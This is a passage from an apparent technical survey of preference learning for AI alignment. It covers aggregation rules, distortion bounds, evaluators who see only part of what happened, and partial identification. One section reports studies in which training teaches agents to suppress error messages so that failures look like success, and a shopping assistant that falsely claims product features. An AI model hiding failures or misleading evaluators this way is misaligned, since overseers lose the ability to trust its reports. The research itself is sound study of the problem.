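Response 2 narrowly beats response 1 in direct comparisons, but response 1 does better against response 3. Raising response 3's share from 2% to 4% changes the winner. The margins in the first two rows are tiny, so the trained policies would be almost identical unless β was very small. The change in the last two rows is larger. Doubling the noise scale makes the logistic curve straighter over the relevant utility gaps, which here brings the Borda order closer to the order of average utilities.

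The paper looks for the same effect in Pew Research Center surveys. In one, Pew asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from very likely to not at all likely. The researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning. The third option had the highest Borda count when they sampled the options equally, although it was no group's first choice. The fourth option had the highest average reward. Moving 20% of the sampling probability between options also changed which had the highest Borda count.

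They chose that question as an illustration but checked 1,519 questions from 19 surveys. Changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of them (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. The rewards came from a choice model fitted to survey answers, so these percentages may not apply to comparisons of language-model responses.

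Different instructions can cause the same problem as different tastes. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some evaluators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these labels and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of jailbreaks, compared with 25% for the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

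They then trained reward models that give each response a distribution of scores. In these models, hidden differences between labels accounted for more of the variation in scores when the two sets were pooled. With one version of the method, ranking responses by a score near the bottom of their distributions reduced the 25% to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%. The method is useful as a warning sign, but the distributions depend on assumptions about their form because pairwise choices alone do not identify them.

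### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the loss can get. They define a method's distortion as the largest possible value of

(highest average utility of any allowed policy) / (average utility of the trained policy)

A distortion of 2 guarantees at least half of the achievable average utility. The maximum covers every population of evaluators, reference model and divergence budget. The main results assume that:

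- Every evaluator's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and their choices follow the logistic formula with a shared noise scale s.
- The developer draws both responses independently from one distribution that includes every response, and collects unlimited comparisons.
- The policy can treat each prompt separately, and must stay within the divergence budget.

The bounds depend on K = 1/s, the largest possible utility gap measured in units of the noise scale. Gölz and colleagues call this quantity β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight. If each evaluator supplies one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

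L(K) = (K/2) × (1 + e^−K) / (1 − e^−K)

The proof constructs a population in which every comparison splits 50–50. With K = 4.6, an evaluator will 99% of the time choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0. Suppose 19% of evaluators get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from the others, while the remaining 81% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. These shares make every comparison split almost evenly, and a small adjustment to them makes the split exact. The special response has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others, but no method can identify it from the comparisons.

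Nash learning achieves this lowest possible distortion. It uses the predictor that Munos and colleagues train on pairs of responses, and training works like a game in which two players each choose a policy within the divergence budget and try to win as many comparisons as possible. The solution is a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Since the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the possible range of gaps, a policy that wins half its comparisons against that opponent can't have a much lower average utility.

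Bradley–Terry training has weaker guarantees, whether through a reward model or DPO. Without a divergence budget, the trained policy always gives the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues put its distortion at no more than L(K)² and, for large K, at no less than roughly K. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) proved an upper limit of 2L(K) when every alternative counts equally. This limit is lower than L(K)² when K is above about 3.8. The table gives the lower of the two upper limits.

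| How often evaluators choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | K | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

The guarantees get worse as evaluators become more consistent, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel.

A divergence budget can make Bradley–Terry training much worse. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular response that the reference model almost never gives, so the policy effectively has to choose between two others, X and Y. With K = 4.6, let 96% of evaluators get a utility of 1 from the popular response, 0.22 from X and 0 from Y, while the other 4% get 1 from Y and 0 from the other two responses. Y wins 4.9% of comparisons against the popular response and X wins 4.6%, so training favours Y even though its average utility is 0.04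 and X's is 0.21.

In constructions of this kind, the distortion grows exponentially with K, and it has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently. Both failures require an unfavourable choice of pairs. When the developer draws comparisons from the reference model, Gölz and colleagues have only the lower bound of about K and leave open how large the distortion can be.

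These ratios also depend on what counts as zero utility, which comparisons can't reveal. Adding 1 to every utility in the example with the special response would turn 0.19 against 0.08 into 1.19 against 1.08, without changing anyone's choices. A good worst-case guarantee also doesn't mean the method has found the average. With only two answers and no divergence budget, Nash learning always gives the answer most evaluators choose, so it would leave out the Pell Grant.

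### Whether average utility is the right target

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) bases its case for average utility on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that both individuals' and society's choices between risky prospects follow expected utility theory. If society also treats people symmetrically, and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, it must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities.

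*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* adds that even unlimited data on each type of evaluator determine that type's rewards only up to a constant. Adding 100 to one type's rewards fits the data equally well but can make another type the worst-off, so maximising the reward of the worst-off type is not well defined. Such constants don't change how a weighted average of the types' rewards ranks the options. The paper proves that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages, possibly with a constant added, have this property.

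Both arguments leave open how to compare one person's utility with another's. The usual methods compare them by assuming that everyone has the same noise scale. If two evaluators care equally about an answer but one chooses more consistently, the consistent evaluator appears to have the larger utility gap and gets more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

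A developer might therefore want the Borda count on purpose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes it as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* treats the same tendency as a fault, with an example about summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | First third of evaluators | Second third | Last third | Average |
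|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the highest Borda count but the lowest average utility. The paper's term for this is "mediocrity promotion", but the medium summary is also the only one that has some utility for everyone. That may be a good reason to choose it for a model that serves the whole public.

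A developer who wants the Borda count should first choose the distribution of alternatives that responses will be judged against, then weight the comparisons to match it. Unlimited comparisons of all the pairs identify the Borda count for that distribution. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) objects that the Borda count can fail to rank first a response that beats every other head to head. Evaluators may also be able to steer the result by misreporting their preferences.

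Without a divergence budget, Nash learning always chooses a response that beats every other, if there is one, and its target does not depend on how often evaluators saw each pair. But with only two responses, if 51% of evaluators prefer one, the policy always gives that one. A developer could also choose not to aim for a single answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish finding one broadly acceptable response from representing the range of preferences.

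### Linking labels to evaluators

If average utility is the target, the developer needs more than anonymous choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proposes recording which labels come in pairs from the same evaluator. Writing d̄ for the average gap, it approximates the pooled choice probability by

E[σ(d)] ≈ σ(d̄) + ½ σ″(d̄) Var(d)

DPO uses only the first term. The second term corrects for disagreement between evaluators, and σ″ is the curvature of the link. A model trained on the paired labels estimates the variance of choice probabilities across evaluators. Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the link at d̄ gives an estimate of Var(d). The two labels in a pair can be for different prompts if the model generalises well enough to predict how one evaluator would answer the same question twice.

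The approximation works best when evaluators differ only moderately. In the grant example, the method would estimate the variance of the gaps at about 1.5 instead of the true 7.8, because most of the minority's gain falls on the flat part of the link, where it barely changes the choice probabilities. This underestimate may help explain why the correction worked better in the paper's simulation when it was made stronger than the theory suggests. With three types of evaluator, DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average utility.

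An exact method exists if one evaluator of every type labels each pair. Suppose there are n equally common types, each following the logistic formula. The odds that all of them choose A, rather than all choosing B, are the product of their individual odds:

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(d₁ + … + dₙ) = exp(n d̄)

The developer can therefore keep only the unanimous records and train with the loss −log σ(nh), where h is the policy's implied reward for the preferred response minus its implied reward for the other response. With unlimited data, this finds the policy that best balances average utility against divergence.

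The drawback is that it discards most of the data. In the grant example, a panel of four high-income evaluators and one low-income evaluator would agree on only about one pair in 170. When they agreed, they would choose the answer with the grant information 7.4 times as often as the other, which gives the correct average gap of 0.4.

The paper proves that this waste is unavoidable for methods that train the policy directly. It considers losses that depend on the responses only through the policy and reference model. With more than three types, any such loss that is consistent, meaning that it finds the best policy given unlimited data, must ignore every record on which the types disagree. A developer therefore has to give up either consistency or the efficient use of labels.

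In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated evaluator types, training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% of test pairs. But the researchers redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't reflect the loss of data from discarding records. They suggest avoiding this trade-off by training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the data for DPO. This uses every record, but the developer has to know each evaluator's type and train more models.

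Weighting labels by evaluator can also work. If low-income evaluators had 45% of the total weight instead of 20%, the pooled choice probability in the grant example would be 60%, and ordinary training would recover the right gap. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that such weights can recover a welfare-weighted average of evaluators' preferences, while weights on anonymous data are far more restrictive. But the correct weight differs from pair to pair, and calculating it requires the utility gaps that the developer wants to estimate.

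Another option is to ask each evaluator about the same pair many times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study this for ranking language models. One of their estimators counts an evaluator's W wins for the first response in n comparisons, and estimates the gap as

s × (H_W − H_{n−W}), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0

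With one comparison, the estimate is s or −s, so its average gives only the pooled choice probability. Each extra comparison adds a term to a series that converges to the evaluator's true gap. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeated comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate.

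Each evaluator may still need to judge the same pair many times when some evaluators feel strongly. In the grant example, this estimator would favour the wrong answer, even with unlimited evaluators, until each had judged the pair 33 times. The judgements would also have to be independent, which is unlikely if people remember their earlier answers. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

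### Using response times

Response times could reveal the strength of a preference without identifying anyone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which an evaluator accumulates noisy evidence about which of two responses, A or B, is better. The running total starts at zero and drifts at an average rate v, which is the evaluator's utility gap between A and B. The evaluator chooses A if the total reaches b first, and B if it reaches −b first.

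The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), the logistic formula with a noise scale of 1/(2b). The average response time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), which falls as the preference gets stronger. With b = 0.5, the high-income evaluators in the grant example take 0.23 units of time on average, and the low-income evaluators take 0.083. If the low-income evaluators' gain were 60 instead of 6, their average response time would fall by a factor of ten, to 0.0083, but their choices would hardly change.

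The estimator gives each choice a score z of 1 for A or −1 for B, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time t, and averages the results. The weight is

w_b(t) = Σ (c_k²/t − 1) exp(−c_k²/(2t)) / Σ (−1)^k c_k exp(−c_k²/(2t)), where c_k = (2k + 1)b

Both sums run over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At b = 0.5, a response time of 0.05 has a weight of 8, while a time of 0.25 has a weight of about 0.3.

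The formula works because, for an evaluator with a given v, the choice and the response time are independent. The average of z is tanh(bv), and Echenique and colleagues chose the weight so that its average is v/tanh(bv), which makes the product of the two averages v. Averaging over evaluators then gives the average utility gap, however their preferences are distributed and even if each evaluator answers only once, so the distortion ratio falls to 1.

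The developer also needs to know b. Echenique and colleagues estimate it mainly from the fastest responses and prove that the average gap remains identified, although this estimate converges slowly. Their result depends on all evaluators having the same b, meaning that they are equally cautious. If they differ, the estimate of b converges to the lowest value in the population, and the average gap will generally be wrong. Developers can estimate b separately for observable groups, such as people using different labelling interfaces, but not for each anonymous evaluator.

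Reading time is a further difficulty, because language-model responses can take minutes to read and people read at different speeds. Echenique and colleagues show how to subtract a fixed delay before the decision begins, but leave delays that vary randomly between evaluators to future work. Very fast answers also get large weights, so a few careless clicks could distort the estimate.

In simulations that followed the drift-diffusion model, the method's error kept shrinking with more data, while the error of a Bradley–Terry model levelled off. Echenique and colleagues also tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and tried to recover the average from anonymous samples of the choices. They compared only the relative weight of money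 and delay, because the overall scale was unknown.

With 5,000 choices, the preferences estimated from choices alone had a cosine similarity of 0.993 to 0.994 with the target preferences, an error of about 6.5 degrees. Adding response times raised the similarity to about 0.998, an error of about 4 degrees. Choices alone already came close in this simple task, where people weighed two numbers they could read at a glance. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, so a developer would have to log them to test whether the method works for long written answers.

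## Checking that a label expresses the intended behaviour

Suppose responses A and B in the rice example give a storage time that is too long, and most evaluators don't know this. They still choose A over C 88% of the time. The percentage accurately describes their choices, and more labels would not change it. But the developer wants safe advice, so the model should give C.

A gap like this can arise even if all evaluators have the same tastes. They may lack a fact, as here, respond to a confident tone, or answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind.

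### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Skalse and colleagues' result, that comparisons of complete trajectories determine the return up to a constant, assumes that evaluators see everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop this assumption. An AI agent may run commands in the background, so that the evaluator sees only a log of the results. In their model, an evaluator who sees log o assigns a probability B(s|o) to each trajectory s that might have produced it. The log's value V(o) is the average return under that belief, and choices depend on the difference between two such values:

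V(o) = Σ B(s|o) G(s)

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(V(o) − V(o′))

Here G(s) is the true return, and the noise scale is 1. Standard training treats the log as if it were the whole trajectory. If a trajectory always produces the same log, training assigns it the value of that log and favours the policy whose logs look best. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem.

In one of their examples, an agent is asked to install CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. It can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it while suppressing error messages. A failed attempt with suppressed errors leaves the same empty log as skipping. The returns below are invented, and the installation works half the time.

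| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | A success message | 6 | 6 |
| Installation failed, errors shown | An error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, errors suppressed | Nothing | −5 | −1 |
| Agent skipped the installation | Nothing | 0 | −1 |

Evaluators who see an empty log think there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the installation, so they value the log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.

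The average return is 1 for a normal attempt, 0.5 for an attempt with hidden errors, and 0 for skipping. Judged by the logs, the averages are 1, 2.5 and −1, so unlimited comparisons would train the agent to hide its errors. Evaluators choose the empty log over the error message 95% of the time, but they would choose the error message 73% of the time if they knew that the empty log hid a failure. Hiding errors still looks like the better policy unless evaluators think an empty log has at least an 80% chance of hiding a failure.

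Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The trained policy looks better to evaluators than the truly best policy because it makes them overestimate its return by 2 on average, compared with 0 for the best policy.

The opposite fault is *overjustification*, where a policy accepts a lower true return so that evaluators underestimate it less. In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, which logs no message when installation succeeds. If evaluators suspect that an empty log means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce a long log that they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these two faults relative to the truly best one. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

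### When the analyst knows what evaluators believe

An analyst who knew the evaluators' beliefs could try to work back from V to the true return G. Lang and colleagues prove that another return function G̃ fits the comparisons equally well exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

Here c is a constant, and G′ is a change in returns whose average under the evaluators' beliefs is zero for every log. The analyst must also be able to produce G′ by altering the rewards of individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the *ambiguity*.

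In the CUDA example, the ambiguity is large. The log shows the same success message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If evaluators think there is a 20% chance that it did, the comparisons determine only this average:

0.2 × (return with errors suppressed) + 0.8 × (return with errors shown) = 6

Returns of 6 and 6 satisfy the equation, but so do returns of 26 and 1. Under the second pair, the best policy is to suppress errors, which gives an average return of 10.5, compared with −1.5 for a normal attempt. So even an analyst with a perfect model of the evaluators' beliefs could train the agent to hide its errors.

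In the NumPy example, knowing the evaluators' beliefs is enough to identify the return, up to a constant. A return is a sum of rewards for states, and the same state can occur in trajectories with different logs, which gives the analyst more equations. As an invented example, suppose evaluators think a hidden failure is 20% likely after one log and 60% likely after another, and otherwise assume that the agent skipped the task. If the logs are worth −1 and −3, and nothing else distinguishes them, the return must be −5 for a hidden failure and 0 for skipping the task.

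*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a belief model as complete when no ambiguity remains. It also shows that the ambiguity does not depend on the true return, so an analyst with a belief model can check whether the model is complete before collecting labels.

Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of evaluators' beliefs cause only small errors in the return. They also simulated evaluators in four versions of the two examples. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluators' beliefs found it three times. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained.

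Learning the evaluators' beliefs is harder. Beliefs and returns affect choices only through V, so the comparisons can't separate the two. For example, evaluators would value an empty log at −1 if they thought a hidden failure was unlikely but very bad, or likely but only slightly bad. Lang and colleagues also note that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, and suggest modelling their expectations about the features that matter to them.

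### Models trained on misled evaluators

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a similar gap with shopping assistants in *RLHS*. The assistant could see a table of product features, but the customer had to rely on what the assistant said. They trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 comparisons for each task, with a larger language model playing the customer and evaluator. A purchase had a utility of −1 if it failed to meet the customer's requirement. If it met the requirement, its utility was positive, and higher for cheaper purchases.

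When the simulated evaluators gave feedback right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One model falsely stated that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When the evaluators saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together. A study with human users also found higher utility and satisfaction when training used simulated outcomes, although a language model provided the training labels.

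The evidence from human evaluators is more disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge answers to questions about long stories. The answers came from a model before and after it was trained with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena comparisons. The evaluators' approval rose by 9.4 percentage points after training, but the model's accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both times, the evaluators accepted 46.7% of the answers before training and 70.2% after.

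In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's code. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The code also cut the stories so short that the language model lacked the information needed to answer about 86–88% of questions. After they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three original setups and did not repeat the human study.

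Their result makes the original study weak evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. But the reward model had only partial observation because it didn't see the story, and a judge that can't check an answer can still reward a persuasive argument for it.

### Reward collected or quality of decisions

Evaluators who see every step may still judge something other than the total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*, which measures how far a sequence of decisions falls short of the best available ones:

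regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

V*(s_t) is the expected return from state s_t if the agent makes the best decisions from then on. Q*(s_t, a_t) is the expected return if the agent takes action a_t in state s_t and then makes the best decisions. The regret model puts the difference in regret between two sequences into the logistic formula, which gives the sequence with less regret a higher probability of being preferred.

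The two models differ on Knox and colleagues' gamble, which yields either a prize or a loss of 10. Taking the gamble is a better decision than taking the safe option if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. The table shows what evaluators who make no errors would choose.

| What evaluators compare | Prize of 9 | Prize of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected | Win over safe, safe over loss | Win over safe, safe over loss |
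| Quality of decisions | Safe over either result of the gamble | Either result of the gamble over safe |

If evaluators compare decisions, the two reward functions imply opposite choices. With logistic errors and a noise scale of 1, they would choose the gamble 38% of the time if the prize is the smaller one and 62% if it is the larger, so about a hundred comparisons would usually distinguish the two reward functions.

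Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the best policies, even if the choices contain no errors. The proof assumes that evaluators can recognise the best decisions, which is less realistic in fields they know little about.

The researchers tested which model describes people better by teaching subjects the rewards in a delivery game and collecting 1,812 choices between short routes from 50 of them. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average prediction loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for reward collected. Guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69, so both models left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

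### Changing what evaluators judge

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether a developer can get evaluators to follow a chosen preference model. They again taught people the rewards in a delivery game, then randomly assigned them to conditions. Some saw each route's total reward or regret beside it, while others learned to calculate one of these quantities. A third set of experiments changed only the wording of the question.

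| Change | Intended basis of choice | People (changed, control) | Shift towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | Reward collected | 39, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Show the quantity | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people | Reward collected | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, then use a new game | Reward collected | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
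| Train people, then use a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | None |
| Change the question | Reward collected | 9, 9 | Small (p < 0.05) |
| Change the question | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significant |

Compared with the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made choices follow the reward collected along each path more closely. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

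In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked 10 people another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make them consider both the reward collected and the position reached. Their choices did not shift significantly towards considering both, but shifted significantly towards regret instead.

The groups in the training and question experiments were very small. The tests also appear to count each label as a separate observation, although each person gave dozens, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. Closer agreement with the assumed model did not always help. People trained to compare the reward collected did so more consistently, but the rewards learned from their choices led to worse policies than those learned from the control group's choices. The researchers attribute this to that model's identification problems.

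For single responses from a language model, the two models of choice largely coincide. The difference matters more for agents and long conversations, where a good decision can have a bad result.

The wording of a question can matter for single responses too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one evaluator and emotionally supportive to another. Asking each evaluator the same question twice won't reveal the difference, because both can answer consistently.

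### When evaluators overlook an option

Economists face a similar problem when they don't know which options a person considered. Someone who buys an expensive insurance policy may prefer it, or may never have looked at the cheaper one. The choice then reflects both preference and attention, so economists can't infer preferences from choices in the usual way.

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, work out what an analyst can infer about people's preferences from their choices when the analyst knows only the minimum number of options each person considers. Suppose users see responses A, B and C together, and 67% pick A, 24% pick B and 9% pick C. If every user considers at least two of the responses, nobody picks their least favourite, so at most 33% of users rank A last. The share who rank A first could be anything from 0% to 100%, because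 any user might have overlooked their favourite.

With two responses, a minimum of one would make the choices uninformative, since each evaluator might have read only the response they chose. A limit on how often this happens restores some information. Let q be the highest probability that any evaluator considers only one response. If p is the share of evaluators who prefer A, Barseghyan and colleagues' inequality gives

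P(A chosen) ≤ q + (1 − q)p

The same inequality holds for B, with 1 − p in place of p. If evaluators choose A 73% of the time and q is 20%, between 66% and 91% prefer A. If q exceeds 46%, the data no longer show that a majority prefers A.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to households' choices of car insurance deductible, the amount a policyholder pays towards a claim. They assumed that each household considered at least three options. Low risk aversion could explain the data only if more than three-quarters of households had not considered every option. An analyst who assumed that all households considered every option could mistake the effect of overlooked options for high risk aversion.

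In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) make stronger assumptions, which let them recover more from choices. They require choices from every possible menu, a default option that people always consider, and a specified rule for how attention works. Together, these let them infer how often people consider each set of options. If some people also consider the full menu, the choices reveal preferences as well as they would in a random utility model with full attention.

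They tested this approach online with 2,135 people and 12,297 choices. The options stayed the same, but the effort needed to understand them varied. An estimated 24% of people chose suboptimally because of limited attention when the effort was high, 17% when it was medium and 4% when it was low. When they tested the high-effort and low-effort choices separately, a standard random utility model fitted both well but implied different preferences in each case. A model that allowed for limited attention could explain the choices with the same preferences at every level of effort. So a model can fit choices well without separating preference from attention.

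Ordinary comparison data lack the varied menus and the default option that this method needs. Both responses appear on the screen, but the label doesn't record whether the evaluator read them.

### Collecting evidence about intention

If all the evaluators had the same instructions and lacked the same fact, the dataset can't show how they would have chosen with other instructions or with that fact. The developer has to collect new evidence to find out.

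| Check | What a difference would show | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the instructions | Labels depend on how the developer asks | Which wording matches the intention |
| Reveal hidden facts to some evaluators | Labels depended on missing information | The effect of facts that nobody revealed |
| Have experts relabel some pairs | Where ordinary evaluators and experts disagree | Whether the experts want what the developer or user wants |

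A developer could vary the instructions by randomly assigning evaluators to answer either "Which answer do you prefer?" or "Which answer would be safer to follow?" With 500 independent labels for each wording, the margin of error for the difference in choice probability is about 5 or 6 percentage points. Even if the two wordings give the same result, evaluators may have misunderstood both in the same way, so it helps to ask some of them how they interpreted the question.

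Random assignment can also test the effect of hidden facts. In the rice example, the developer could show the official storage time to a randomly chosen half of the evaluators. If the share choosing A over C fell from 88% to 30% in that half, the original preference must have depended largely on not knowing the official advice. For an agent, the developer could reveal the full record of its commands, or wait for the outcome, as in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

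How the developer presents the new information can also mislead people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers users judged correct were wrong. This share was especially high when users saw an explanation supporting the answer, and lowest when they saw points for and against it. A developer should therefore show people the facts, not just the model's case for its answer.

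Experts should relabel a random sample of pairs, including those on which the original evaluators agreed. Relabelling only disputed pairs would miss mistakes that all the evaluators made. If experts reverse 15% of 500 labels, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 3 percentage points. The experts also need enough time and access to the relevant facts, or they may repeat the original mistakes. An expert might still prefer a technically complete answer when the user wanted a short one, so the developer may need to ask the people who wrote the prompts.

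Filtering out inconsistent evaluators doesn't replace these checks. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent evaluators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the verdicts depend on whose ratings the developer keeps, but it doesn't show which verdicts are right.

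## Computing bounds and deciding under them

A developer may have to choose a policy before anyone has the evidence that would identify the quantity of interest. They can still report the identified set and look for a policy that does reasonably well across it.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

Molinari's advice to start from the data alone and add assumptions in steps follows a line of research that Charles Manski began in 1989 with missing-data problems, such as polls in which some people never answer the call.

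The same steps apply when evaluators skip comparisons. Suppose a developer randomly assigns evaluators to lower or higher pay, shows every evaluator responses A and B, and lets them skip the comparison.

| Pay | Share who answer | Share of those who choose A | Possible share of the whole group preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 60% | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| Higher | 80% | 65% | 52% to 72% |

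At the bottom of each range, nobody who skipped prefers A, and at the top they all do. The developer can then add assumptions:

1. **Pay does not change preferences.** Random assignment makes the groups alike, so the true share must lie in both ranges, between 52% and 70%. Econometricians call these limits intersection bounds.
2. **People who skip prefer A at least as often as people who answer.** The share must then be at least 65%, so the range shrinks to between 65% and 70%.
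3. **Skipping has nothing to do with preference.** This replaces the second assumption and should give a single figure, but it gives 50% for one group and 65% for the other. The data contradict it.

A developer who started from the third assumption and pooled two groups of equal size would have reported 59% and might never have noticed the conflict.

### Bounds on rankings by linear programming

Questions about which preferences occur together need more calculation. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, answer them with linear programs, which find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Their method has three steps:

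1. Treat the share of people who hold each possible ranking as an unknown. No share can be negative, and the shares add up to 1.
2. For each observed choice probability, require the shares of the rankings that would lead to that choice to add up to it.
3. Write the quantity of interest as a sum of shares, and find its minimum and maximum.

Every value between the minimum and maximum is also possible, because a blend of two populations that fit the data fits the data too.

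Suppose a user asks about a sore knee. Response A lists warning signs to look for, B recommends rest and ice, and C tells the user to see a doctor. Evaluators choose A over B, B over C and A over C 60% of the time each. If p_ABC is the share who rank A first, B second and C third, the constraints are:

p_ABC + p_ACB + p_CAB = 0.6 (A over B)

p_ABC + p_BAC + p_BCA = 0.6 (B over C)

p_ABC + p_ACB + p_BAC = 0.6 (A over C)

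All six shares add up to 1. The share who rank A first is p_ABC + p_ACB. It can't exceed 60%, because everyone who ranks A first prefers A to B. It can't be below 20% either. At most 40% of evaluators prefer B to A and another 40% prefer C to A, which leaves at least 20% who prefer A to both. These two populations reach the limits:

| Ranking, best first | Fewest rank A first | Most rank A first |
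|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20% | 60% |
| B, A, C | 40% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 40% | 0% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 40% |

A wins both of its comparisons in each population. In the left-hand population, though, A is the least common favourite and nobody ranks it last, while in the right-hand population it is the most common favourite and 40% of evaluators rank it last.

Combining ranges that were computed separately may include impossible combinations. If 60% of evaluators rank A first, B and C could each be the favourite of 0% to 40%, but they cannot both be at 40% because their combined share cannot exceed 40%. Molinari calls a set that includes such impossible combinations an outer region.

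Added assumptions can narrow the range to a point, but which point depends on the assumption. Suppose evaluators judge the responses by caution, with A in the middle, and nobody ranks the middle response last. Then exactly 20% of evaluators rank A first. If they judge by length instead, with A the longest and C the shortest, B is in the middle and exactly 60% rank A first. Both assumptions are plausible and fit the percentages perfectly. The data do rule out putting C in the middle, because at least 20% of evaluators must rank it last.

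A weaker assumption is easier to defend. The share who rank A first is always 20 percentage points higher than the share who rank it last, so if the developer assumes that at most 10% rank A last, between 20% and 30% rank it first.

One possible assumption is that everyone prefers an option that is better on every measured quality. Sher and colleagues prove that this isn't enough to identify the distribution of rankings if more than three options trade one quality off against another.

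Sher and colleagues also show that some useful quantities are identified when the full distribution is not. If people choose from every possible menu, their choices determine how many rank each option first, second, third and so on. Choices from a combined menu also determine how many people would be better off with one menu than with another. For example, a developer might show users A and C instead of A and B. The users who gain are those who would pick C from all three. With only the pairwise percentages, the share who gain could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

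### Bounds on average utility

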